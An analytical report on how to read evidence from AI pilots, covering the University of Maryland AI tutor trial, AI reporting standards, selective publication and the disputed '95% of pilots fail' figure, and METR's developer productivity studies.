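The University of Maryland tested its own AI tutor before deciding whether to give it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. The tutor, the Virtual Study Assistant, ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. It drew its answers from course materials that each instructor selected. By default it answered questions directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards the answer.

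Liu and colleagues grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomised them within those groups. Half added the tutor to their course pages and half taught without it. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, or 3.7 points if marks have a standard deviation of 10 points. Participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

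The evidence was weaker for all the courses combined. The working paper estimates that grades fell by 0.27 standard deviations. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, another version by Liu and colleagues, reports a fall of 0.29, with a p-value below 0.10. That misses the usual 0.05 threshold, so the result is null by convention, even though the estimate is large.

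Few students used the tutor. Bartanen (2026) quotes the paper's figures in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* About 15% of the students with access used the tutor at least once, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses, and only two instructors ended the term in tutoring mode. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

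#### Why the grades are hard to explain

Dividing the effect of the offer by take-up gives −0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about −2.5 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to below 99% of it. The same calculation for participation gives −6. A tutor that many of its users opened only once can't plausibly have had effects this large.

The two figures may not cover the same students. The 0.37 comes from sections of the same course, while the 15% appears to cover every student with access. Since use was so uneven, take-up in those sections could have been quite different. But it would have had to be 74% to bring the tutor's effect on users down to −0.5, which is still large. The estimates for all courses avoid the mismatch and imply an effect on users of −1.8 or −1.9.

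Something must be wrong with the assumption that the offer affected only users, or with the estimate of 0.37 itself. To see how much non-users would have to contribute, write the effect of the offer as a weighted average:

−0.37 = 0.15 × (effect on users) + 0.85 × (effect on non-users)

If the tutor lowered its users' grades by 0.5 standard deviations, non-users' grades must have fallen by about 0.35. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held for students who had access to the tutor but didn't use it.

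#### What Liu and colleagues think happened

Liu and colleagues write that readers must consider the "broader AI environment in the university and society". In *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (2026), a critical commentary on AI in schools, L O L G O P argues that having the tutor in a course made AI seem expected or permissible, so students worked differently even if they never opened it. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, notes that students could also use other, private AI tools. A student who took the tutor's presence as permission might have done the homework with ordinary ChatGPT and learned less.

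This could have happened, and it would make the offer harmful in a way that would not appear in any usage log. If it did happen, students in courses with the tutor should report using other chatbots more than students in the control group. Such a difference would support the explanation, though students may be reluctant to admit using other chatbots. Liu and colleagues highlight a survey finding that students who used the tutor were more likely than non-users in the same courses to say they had asked their instructors fewer questions, but this is less helpful here because it concerns the 15% who used the tutor.

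#### Bartanen's objection, and the role of chance

Bartanen, an education professor, praises the randomisation and the description of the experiment but thinks many of the paper's main claims are unsupported or wrong. He would have expected so little use to have no effect, and he argues that large negative effects "lack face validity". He considers low use the most important finding and objects that it is missing from the abstract. He also thinks "tutoring" is the wrong word for a chatbot that mostly answered one-off questions.

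Liu and colleagues partly agree on that last point. They write that their findings concern the tutor as they configured and introduced it, and do not establish the effects of more structured tutoring. Bartanen could make his case because they had disclosed take-up and modes.

Chance is a serious alternative explanation. The trial had 2,379 students but randomised only 30 instructors, who presumably differ in how strictly they mark. Matching by course makes the content similar, but it doesn't stop a few strict markers from landing in the same group. The participation measure has a similar weakness, because it depends partly on how many quizzes and discussions an instructor sets online.

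If the p-value for the estimate of 0.29 lies between 0.05 and 0.10, the standard error is about 0.15 to 0.18, and the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. If the tutor raised or lowered its users' grades by 0.2 standard deviations, the average effect of offering it would be only 0.03 at 15% take-up, and detecting that would take roughly 200 times as much information. The trial was therefore unlikely to show whether the tutor helped the students who used it.

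*AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* (Clark, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), a conference session by university staff, describes an investigation with over 40 instructors and 3,000 students, but the paper reports 30 instructors and 2,379 students. The difference doesn't matter if the other instructors left before the random assignment, or if the larger figures include people outside the trial. If instructors left afterwards, perhaps because the tutor was not working well for them, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

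The university could easily check the main result by comparing the same instructors' grades and online participation in earlier terms. If the instructors who got the tutor gave lower grades before it existed, the fall is mostly a difference between instructors. If the two groups matched, the evidence for a real effect on whole classes is much stronger.

For now, the trial is weak evidence that the tutor harms learning and good evidence that simply adding it to course pages attracts few students. The provost told Palmer that the study had produced no clear findings, and the university has put the wider rollout on hold. The hold is sensible, since neither explanation for the lower grades is a reason to make the same offer to more students.

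### What reporting standards require

Medicine has the most developed reporting rules. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the main standard for reporting randomised trials. Researchers who follow it state the version of the AI system, the skills its users needed, how they handled poor-quality input, how the output fed into decisions, and whether others can obtain the system or its code. They also report any analysis of the system's errors.

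DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, applies to early, small-scale use of AI decision support with real patients, which makes it closer to a typical pilot. It covers training, changes to the system during the study, how often people used the system and how closely they kept to its intended use. A hospital that followed it would have to publish the kind of usage figures that were so important at Maryland.

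Both standards predate the wide use of chatbots, and neither specifically requires researchers to report the instructions given to a language model, the settings that control its answers or the limits on its use. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 guideline for health research on language models, covers instructions and settings. Some researchers report more than the older standards require. For example, Agweyu and colleagues published the model settings for their Kenyan trial and disclosed an error that gave some control clinicians access to the tool. None of these standards directly requires researchers to report whether the supplier's staff did part of the work behind the scenes, and most company pilots never reach a medical journal that might enforce the standards.

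Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which is not limited to medicine, central government departments must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The record lists the tool's owner and any supplier, and describes its purpose, model, data, human oversight and risks.

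*DBT: Redbox*, the Department for Business and Trade's record of an internal AI tool that searches and summarises documents, is a useful example of disclosing operating conditions. About 200 people were in the trial by February 2025, and about 50 used the tool each day. Users had to verify the output themselves. A dedicated team maintained Redbox daily, ran biweekly webinars and followed up problems that users posted in a shared channel. If the department had given Redbox to 4,000 staff and kept the same team, each user would have had a twentieth of that support.

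The record also reveals gaps in the standard. It omits Redbox's instructions, any usage limits and the results of the trial. To find the instructions, readers have to search the tool's public source code, which DBT links to. DBT gives the model as Claude 3 Sonnet, but under "model architecture" it links to Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model, so readers can't be entirely certain which one staff used. The trial officially ended on 31 March 2025 and the record appeared on 16 October, too late for another department planning a similar trial that spring.

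### When a supplier will not disclose

A supplier that refuses to disclose operating conditions leaves the buyer without that information, but the refusal doesn't prove that the supplier is hiding human workers. Publishing a system's instructions can help attackers get around its safeguards, and a small firm that rents its model from a larger one may not know exactly which version it was using.

If the pilot went well, the buyer should credit the result to the whole service, including any people and special settings behind it, and expect worse results in wide use, since most undisclosed conditions make a system perform better than it would in ordinary use. If the pilot went badly, the buyer can reject the product without concluding that the underlying technology is poor. A supplier that refused to name its model beforehand has a weak case if it later blames an outdated version. It can reopen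 the question by disclosing both the pilot version and the newer one and letting the buyer test them on the same cases.

Buyers can measure take-up from their own login records. To check whether people are doing some of the software's work, they can send identical requests at noon and at three in the morning, or suddenly send ten times the usual volume, and time the replies. People work in shifts and fall behind when a queue grows, but computers can also slow down under load, so a delay is only a reason to ask more questions. A stronger test is to run the software in the buyer's own computing account, where supplier staff have no access.

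Readers can also estimate how much hidden work could have changed the result. Suppose a supplier's system settles 900 of 1,000 insurance claims correctly, and the supplier admits that two staff spent 20 hours each on "quality support" but won't say what they did. If a person can settle a claim in 5 minutes, the staff could have settled 480 claims in that time, so the software may have settled as few as 420 correctly on its own. An insurer that would buy the system at 420 can go ahead without knowing what the staff did, but one that needs 800 should make disclosure a condition of any larger contract.

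## Which pilots get reported and how failure rates are counted

Many organisations try an AI system and never publish anything about it, so buyers and journalists judge AI pilots from a small sample. Some pilots are in that sample only because of how they turned out, which is called selective reporting.

### How pilots drop out of the record

Suppliers publicise the results that help them sell. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which students who used Guided Learning, a feature of its Gemini assistant, gained 0.258 standard deviations. In *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate*, the education company Eedi pointed out that Stanford researchers had counted its 2025 tutoring trial among only 20 high-quality causal studies out of more than 800. Both trials may be sound, but a buyer who reads the announcements doesn't learn how many other trials the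 companies ran.

Governments also promote favorable results. In a press release, the UK government called the 26 minutes a day that Copilot users said they saved "a significant productivity boost".

Contracts can stop customers from discussing their pilots. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), the source of the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, contains only anonymised company data and quotations, to comply with disclosure policies and confidentiality agreements. Failed projects often end without a write-up, because the team has moved on and the manager who backed the project has little to gain from explaining what went wrong.

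Officials may publish results long after a pilot ends. The Department for Work and Pensions finished its Copilot trial in March 2025, and Markson reported the results in February 2026. Those results were favourable, so a delay doesn't necessarily mean the results were bad.

Newspapers skew the picture towards failure, because a collapse makes a better story than a 2% gain. Some of the coverage of DBT's Copilot evaluation was skewed this way. People who read the news can therefore form the opposite view of a technology from people who read suppliers' case studies.

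### What selection does to the average

Suppose 100 organisations pilot the same assistant, and it raises output by 2% in each. Each pilot has a standard error of 5%, which the insurance claims office would get with about 72 people in each group. A measured gain is significant only if it is at least 9.8% (1.96 × 5). To reach that, a pilot has to overestimate the true effect by 7.8 percentage points, or 1.56 standard errors, and about 6 of the 100 would do so by chance.

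If organisations publish only significant gains, about six pilots appear. Their average is the true effect plus the standard error multiplied by the height of the normal curve at 1.56 and divided by the share of the curve beyond that point:

2 + 5 × (0.118 ÷ 0.059) ≈ 12%

The published record overstates the benefit by a factor of six, although every organisation measured its own pilot honestly. The table shows what readers would see under other rules.

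| What gets published | Pilots published | Average measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 2% gain |
| Only significant gains | about 6 | 12% gain |
| Significant gains and a tenth of the rest | about 15 | 5.5% gain |
| Only significant losses | about 1 | 11.5% loss |

If all 100 organisations published, a reader could combine the results and get a standard error of 0.5% and an interval from 1% to 3%. That would settle whether the assistant helps, even though almost every pilot was inconclusive by itself.

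In the same example, 94 of the 100 pilots would show no significant gain. A journalist could accurately report that 94% of pilots had failed to demonstrate a benefit, even though the assistant had helped in all of them.

Selection biases the results much less when pilots are large. With 25 times as many people, each pilot would have a standard error of 1%. About half would then find a significant gain, and those gains would average 2.8%, not far from the true gain.

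Selection can also happen inside a single pilot. Suppose a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes for a tool that does nothing. The chance that at least one of them shows a significant gain is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰), and if the team reports only that outcome, the pilot looks like a success.

Buyers can protect themselves by asking a supplier how many pilots it has run in total. Three significant successes in four pilots are impressive, but a useless product would produce three in 120 on average by chance alone.

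### What happened when economists saw every trial

To measure this distortion, researchers need a complete list of trials, including unpublished ones. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, had one for nudges, which are light-touch attempts to change people's behaviour, such as a reminder or a clearer letter. Two American "nudge units", which test nudges for government agencies, gave them the results of all 165 trials they had run from 2015 to July 2019. Of these, 87% had never appeared in a working paper or journal.

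DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 trials run by nudge units with 26 randomised trials from academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up of things like vaccinations or savings plans by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

The median treatment group had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the nudge unit trials. More than four times as many journal trials had a best result just above the significance threshold as just below it. The nudge units' results showed no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials with no significant result had about a 10% chance of being published, though that estimate is uncertain.

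The working paper concluded that selective publication, made worse by small samples, could account for the whole gap between 8.7 and 1.4. In the journal version, *RCTs to scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos lowered this to about 70%, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges, such as more face-to-face contact in the trials published in journals, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

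The 1.4-point gain in the full record is still worthwhile when sending a different letter costs almost nothing. But people who relied on published work expected too much. Forecasters, who were mostly familiar with the published studies, typically predicted 4 points for the nudge units' trials, while people who worked with nudges for a living predicted about 2.

AI assistants differ from letters, so readers should not discount suppliers' claims by the same factor. But AI pilots share the conditions that caused the distortion. Most have far fewer than 484 people in each group, and nobody requires the organisers to publish.

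#### Why researchers undervalue null results

Some of the selection happens because experts think less of a study with a null result. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists descriptions of hypothetical studies and randomly varied the main result. In one, researchers gave low-income students $8,000 towards college. Half the economists who saw it read that the share of students finishing a degree rose by 6.6 percentage points, and the other half read that it rose by 1.1 points, with a standard error of 2.9 points in both cases.

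Across all the studies, economists thought a study with a null result was 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published, a relative drop of 24.9%, which implies a fall from about 57% to 43%. They also rated the same study lower in quality and importance when its result was null. Journal editors penalized null results as much as PhD students did.

Imprecision is not a good reason for journals to prefer the "successful" version of the college aid result to the null one, because the two intervals were equally wide. The null interval ran from 4.6 points lower to 6.8 points higher, which included the larger effect, and the successful one ran from 0.9 to 12.3 points higher. In a further experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers mistakenly judged null results to be much less precise, even though the standard errors were identical.

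The economists were judging invented studies, and only 3.4% of those invited took part. The penalty is also much smaller than the selection that DellaVigna and Linos estimated. The two findings can both be true if much of the loss happens earlier, when researchers who expect a poor reception don't write up the study. A council with a disappointing pilot has even less reason to write it up, since its staff don't need publications to advance their careers.

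### Where the 95% failure rate came from

Challapally and colleagues produced their report in July 2025 with NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that builds infrastructure for networks of AI agents. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI initiatives that companies had made public.

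They described how far organisations had got with custom tools, meaning systems built or adapted for a particular task, and with general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Success among those that piloted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| General chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |

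The 95% is every organisation except the 5% in the first row, including the 80% that never piloted a custom tool. Half of those never looked at one. Among organisations that ran a pilot, 75% did not succeed. Wiblin (2026) made the same correction in a podcast episode, and compared the original figure to counting people who have never been on a date as having failed marriages.

#### What the 5% is a share of

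Challapally and colleagues caused some of the confusion by applying the 5% to several things. In their summary, they write that 95% of organisations get "zero return" and that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" extract millions in value. Later, they say that 5% of custom tools reach production and that 5% of enterprises use AI tools in their workflows at scale. Their chart supports only a statement about organisations.

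They also define success in two ways. Beside the chart, a custom tool counts as successfully implemented if users or executives reported a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means that the organisation deployed the tool beyond the pilot and had measurable indicators of performance. A tool that staff use every day for a modest, measurable saving meets the second definition but may not meet the first. Organisations counted as unsuccessful under either definition may still have had some return.

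Challapally and colleagues also write that tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools that firms built themselves about 33% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with either the 5% or the 25%. If both groups deployed at least a third of their tools, it is odd that only 5% of custom tools reached production. "Deployment" may have had a looser meaning here. In their table, they also label nearly identical numbers as shares of all deployments rather than success rates.

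#### Why 75% is not the right figure for pilots either

The corrected rate counts firms, but the headline was about pilots. If 12 firms each run four pilots and three of the firms each get one to work, 75% of the firms have failed, compared with 94% of the pilots (45 of 48). The interviewers asked each firm how many pilots it had launched since January 2024 and how many were now running at scale. Those answers would have given a failure rate for pilots, but the report contains only percentages of organisations. Wiblin's conclusion that the headline was "100% wrong" therefore goes too far. The headline was unsupported, but the true failure rate for pilots could be higher or lower than 75%.

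Some of those firms' pilots had probably not finished. Challapally and colleagues found that large firms took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full implementation. At that pace, a firm that began a pilot in October 2024 would not have finished when the interviews ended in June 2025, and the chart has no category for work in progress. If four of the 12 firms were still going, three had succeeded and five had stopped, the failure rate among finished cases would be five out of eight, or 63%. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that their six-month observation period may have been too short and may understate success.

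The sample is also very small. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin assumes, about ten organisations piloted a custom tool and two or three succeeded. Three successes out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the success rate. Leaders who attend AI conferences and agree to interviews may not be typical, which the report lists as a limitation. The pilots date from 2024 and early 2025, so even a precise figure would describe systems that suppliers have since replaced.

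#### The explanation and who stood to gain from it

Challapally and colleagues blame a "learning gap". They say most custom tools don't remember feedback or adapt to how a firm works, so people go back to ChatGPT for quick jobs and to colleagues for important ones. They advise firms to buy adaptable tools from outside partners instead of building them, and to look to AI agents with memory. They name NANDA among the frameworks that will help.

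Wiblin objects that all four authors were developing or selling agent technology and did not declare a conflict of interest. The acknowledgements describe what NANDA builds, but readers who saw only the headline would not have known this. The explanation could still be true, and complaints that a tool repeats its mistakes are believable, but the survey only partly supports the explanation. Participants rated people's unwillingness to adopt new tools as the biggest barrier to wider use, followed by worries about the quality of the output.

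#### How the figure spread

*MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), a *Fortune* article of 18 August, ran under the headline "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". According to Wiblin, *Fortune* reported 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, two to three times the real numbers, and readers had to request the report itself through an online form. Other outlets repeated the claim, and it contributed to a fall in technology shares.

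In February 2026, Wiblin still considered the 95% failure rate for AI projects to be one of the most enduring statistics used to argue that AI is overhyped. Explanations of that rate, such as INSEAD Knowledge's, are of little use if the rate is wrong.

Denominators are easy to get wrong. Challapally and colleagues write that workers at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools, but their chart gives 90% as the share of employees. The written summary of Wiblin's episode also gives the figure as a share of employees.

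### Comparing failure rates

In McKinsey's 2025 survey on the state of AI, 61% of organisations reported no effect from AI on company-wide operating profit, another widely quoted figure. The survey had 1,993 participants in 105 countries, so it doesn't have NANDA's problem of relying on a handful of cases. Little had changed in the 2026 edition, in which 37% reported some effect.

This figure does not measure how often pilots fail. Suppose a company with an annual operating profit of £50 million runs a pilot in its claims department that saves £100,000 a year. The pilot may have been an excellent investment, but it raised profit by only 0.2%, so an executive filling in a survey would probably report no effect.

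| Figure | Share of what | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (Challapally and colleagues) | All organisations in the sample, with or without a pilot | Marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit |
| 75% (recalculated) | Organisations that piloted a custom tool | The same |
| 61% (McKinsey) | Organisations in a survey | Any effect on the whole company's operating profit |
| 94% (the 100 imaginary pilots) | Pilots of an assistant that works | A statistically significant gain |

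These rates don't contradict each other, but none of them is the probability that a manager's own pilot will fail. To estimate that, the manager would need to know how many similar pilots organisations started and how each one turned out.

### Registering pilots before they start

Researchers who pre-register a study publish their plan, including the main outcome, the number of participants and the analysis, before they collect data. They can't measure 20 outcomes and then present the best one as the main outcome they had planned. Outsiders can also see when a registered study has no published results. As far as DellaVigna and Linos could tell, none of the journal papers in their sample were pre-registered.

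Registration doesn't guarantee publication, so some researchers want a commitment to publish as well. Chopra (2023), in a summary also called *The Null Result Penalty*, argues that journals should review papers before the results are known, judging them by their question and design. An organisation can do something similar by agreeing on a publication date with its supplier before the pilot begins, when neither side knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

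A register takes little work to keep. The nudge units recorded every trial's plan and result internally, whatever the outcome, and DellaVigna and Linos's study depended on those records. A hospital group or government department that runs dozens of AI pilots could keep one line for each, listing the system and version, dates, number of users, main outcome, and result or reason for stopping.

Existing public registers provide only some of the information needed to calculate failure rates. Britain's transparency records don't have to include trial results. A researcher could compare American agencies' lists of their AI uses from successive years and count how many pilots became deployments. This would give a failure rate with a known denominator, but it wouldn't show whether the deployed systems worked.

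### Redbox and the cost of publishing late

Redbox, DBT's internal AI tool, went through two trials that received very different publicity. The first lasted three months and involved 15 people. Laing (2024) described it in *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT* in November 2024, quoting enthusiastic users, but stressed that it was early days and that the department was measuring the benefits carefully.

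The larger trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025. The Department for Business and Trade published its 53-page evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), on 28 September 2026, about 18 months after the trial ended.

By then the tool had changed substantially. The government team that wrote the original Redbox retired its code in December 2025. In February 2026, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) explained in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* that DBT had renamed its version and rebuilt it around specific jobs, such as checking submissions to ministers. Nearly eight months before the evaluation came out, they illustrated the tool's value with a policy adviser's praise and advised other departments to "measure carefully before claiming efficiency gains". In July 2026 the government replaced DBT with a new department.

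Publishing the full evaluation was still better than filing it away, as many organisations would have done. DBT's own staff may well have seen the findings much earlier. The delay mainly hurt other departments, which in 2025 could read what a few users liked about Redbox, but not the evaluation, before choosing their own assistants. A two-page summary in summer 2025, followed by the full report, would have avoided most of that harm.

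### Accelerate's promise to publish everything

Accelerate, an American education nonprofit, commissioned independent evaluations of AI tools in classrooms during the 2025–26 school year, covering about 21,000 students in 14 states. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), published on 23 September, it promised to release a synopsis of every study over the following months, "whether the findings are encouraging, disappointing, or inconclusive". Every school district and supplier had agreed to take part before knowing the results.

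The timing of that agreement matters most, because a supplier that can withdraw after seeing the data will tend to do so when the data are bad. Accelerate also has some record of supporting research with disappointing results. It funded Robinson and colleagues, who found that encouraging pupils to use an AI reading platform did not improve their reading.

Accelerate's announcement does not give the number of studies or list them, so outsiders can't yet check whether all of them are published. A synopsis may leave out details that a buyer needs, such as the model version or the share of students who used the tool. Accelerate also chose suppliers that were already established in schools, and suppliers with weak products may be less willing to volunteer for an evaluation. Even if the published studies describe these products fairly, they could therefore make the wider market look better than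 it is.

The studies compare students who used a tool with similar students who did not, without assigning them at random, so some of any benefit could come from the users being keener. Publishing every result prevents selective reporting, but it doesn't correct this bias.

### How thin the record is in education

Stanford University's SCALE Initiative keeps a public repository of research on AI in schools, and its researchers have counted how many of the papers can show cause and effect. In a review published in March 2026, they found 20 among 818. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the count to 52 among 1,686, about 3%.

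Of the 868 new papers in the update, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments (which compare groups without random assignment). An AI model screened the papers and passed 97 to human reviewers, who accepted 32. Only about one in six of the studies designed to measure an effect met the standard.

Few of the 52 papers apply directly to American schools. Only six studied students or teachers in US primary or secondary schools, all of them among the 32 new papers. Walker and colleagues also found no evidence yet on whether learning gains last.

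This filter differs from the one that distorts suppliers' case studies, because Walker and colleagues chose papers for their methods rather than their results. The SCALE Initiative lists the University of Maryland's negative result for its AI tutor beside the positive one for Goblins. It also lists a study that found using ChatGPT for schoolwork had almost no effect on high school test scores and ruled out gains above roughly 0.04 standard deviations. Someone reading only suppliers' websites would be unlikely to find the negative and null results.

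But the repository can contain only what somebody wrote up. It draws mainly on preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review, so a district that tried a chatbot for a term and dropped it will not appear. Walker and colleagues also warn that the automated screening may discard some good studies.

School districts are making opposite decisions from the same evidence. Accelerate notes that New York City and Los Angeles moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms in September 2026, while Miami-Dade had given Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students.

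## Whether a result still holds for newer models and wider use

A published result describes one version of an AI system used by one group of people. A manager who reads it in late 2026 usually has to extrapolate twice, from the version tested to its successor and from the pilot's staff and sites to everyone else. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledged the first problem when they described their result in Kenya as tied to one model version. Either extrapolation can be wrong even if the other is right. For example, a new model might write much better letters for the council, but the offices that never volunteered for the pilot might still have few letters to write.

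The best evidence on whether a result holds for newer models comes from software development, where METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, ran much the same experiment twice within a year.

### METR's trial in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested AI tools on the ordinary work of 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025. On average, the developers had contributed to their open-source project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

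Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between developers largely cancelled out.

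Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% figure adjusts for the AI tasks being slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. METR also asked economists and machine learning experts to predict the result, and they expected savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

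Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The trial was too small to test each explanation properly, so these are informed guesses. A new model changes the AI's reliability, but not the size of a project or how well its developers know it. The researchers warned that the slowdown might not apply to newcomers or small projects, and that later models might speed up the same developers on the same projects.

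### Why METR distrusts its second study

METR began a new experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so both results are null. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a saving of about 6%, with an interval from roughly 16% less time to 5% more.

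METR called these data an unreliable signal because of who took part and which tasks they brought:

- More developers than before refused to join, because they did not want to do half their work without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.
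- Some developers left tasks unfinished if METR assigned them to the group without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.
- Some ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

The missing developers and tasks are probably the ones that AI helped most. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on tasks that developers submit and 40% on tasks they hold back, and that all tasks would take equally long without it. If developers hold back one task in ten, the average saving across all their work is 7.6%, but the study reports 4%. If they hold back four in ten, the true average is 18.4%. METR reported the share of developers who withheld tasks but not the share of tasks withheld, so the size of the bias is unknown. METR thought the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks.

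Neither confidence interval accounts for this bias, so METR could find two null results and still think it likely that AI had sped developers up by early 2026. The change between the studies also suggests a speedup. The estimate went from 19% more time to 18% less, and if the two estimates were independent, the p-value for that change would be about 0.02. But the ten developers who came back may differ from the six who did not, and they were choosing their tasks differently in the second study.

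METR's argument also relies on conversations with participants, which is its weak point because participants badly misjudged their own speed in the first trial. Their refusal to work without AI is better evidence than a survey answer because it cost them $50 an hour. Still, people may prefer AI because it makes work easier, even if it doesn't make them faster. Domenic Denicola, who took part in the first trial as the maintainer of the jsdom project, found repetitive tasks more engaging with AI but did not think they went faster.

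The most reasonable reading is that the tools of late 2025 probably sped these developers up, but nobody has measured well by how much. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts claiming that the follow-up had shown an 18% productivity boost. Those posts quoted the estimate for ten people and ignored both its interval and METR's warning.

### What researchers have found since February 2026

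METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and made them 3 times as fast. METR expects speed to exceed value because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, so keen users are probably overrepresented. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial covered different groups, but METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed.

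In November, METR tried a design that avoids the refusals. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant got AI. METR randomly gave each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and all had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast.

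Nobody has to work without AI in this design, and nobody can withhold a task. But the design can't measure whether either model makes people faster than working without AI. If the older model had made people 20% slower, a newer model 1.8 times as fast would make them about 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI. If the older model had doubled their speed, the newer model would make them 3.6 times as fast. The result also comes from one task with a clear score, which suits AI better than most office work does.

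### From willing sites to everyone else

Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) studied 111 randomised trials of a programme by the American company Opower, which sent households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the effect at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. The first ten trials were sound, but their sites were unusual. The early utilities tended to serve more environmentally minded areas, where customers responded more. Utilities had also started with the households that used the most energy, so the effect shrank as they extended the programme.

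AI pilots usually start in offices whose managers are keen to take part. Suppose a council has ten offices of equal size, and the three with the keenest managers volunteer. The AI assistant saves 4 minutes a letter there, exactly enough to cover its cost, but would save only 1 minute a letter in the other seven. The average saving across all ten would be 1.9 minutes ((3 × 4 + 7 × 1) ÷ 10), less than half of what the council needs to break even. A larger pilot in the same three offices would estimate their saving more precisely but still wouldn't measure the saving across all ten.

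In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), the economist John List gives five reasons why promising ideas have smaller effects when organisations expand them. The first result may have been a fluke, the early participants or conditions may have been unrepresentative, wide use may cause side effects, and costs may rise with scale. Side effects are easy to miss in a small AI pilot. If 50 caseworkers send letters faster, the approval team may absorb the extra work, but 5,000 caseworkers would swamp it. Costs may rise if, for example, a pilot relies on the council's two best trainers, because the council can't hire a hundred more like them at the same salary.

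In software, results at a favourable site can be far from those at an ordinary one. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues disagree with, estimated what this means for a researcher's total output. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. AI may write longer code for the same job, and allowing for that lowers the figure to about 2. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5.

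Chen and Stratton studied ordinary firms, using data up to March 2026. Adopting AI agents led developers to add 30% more lines of code, far below the eightfold increase among Anthropic's contributors. They think their estimates are lower than other researchers' because they count everyone at a firm that adopts a tool, including people who rarely use it. Anthropic's contributors were also using newer models, build AI for a living and may have had access to models before customers did. A company that buys the same model for its payroll department can't expect either increase.

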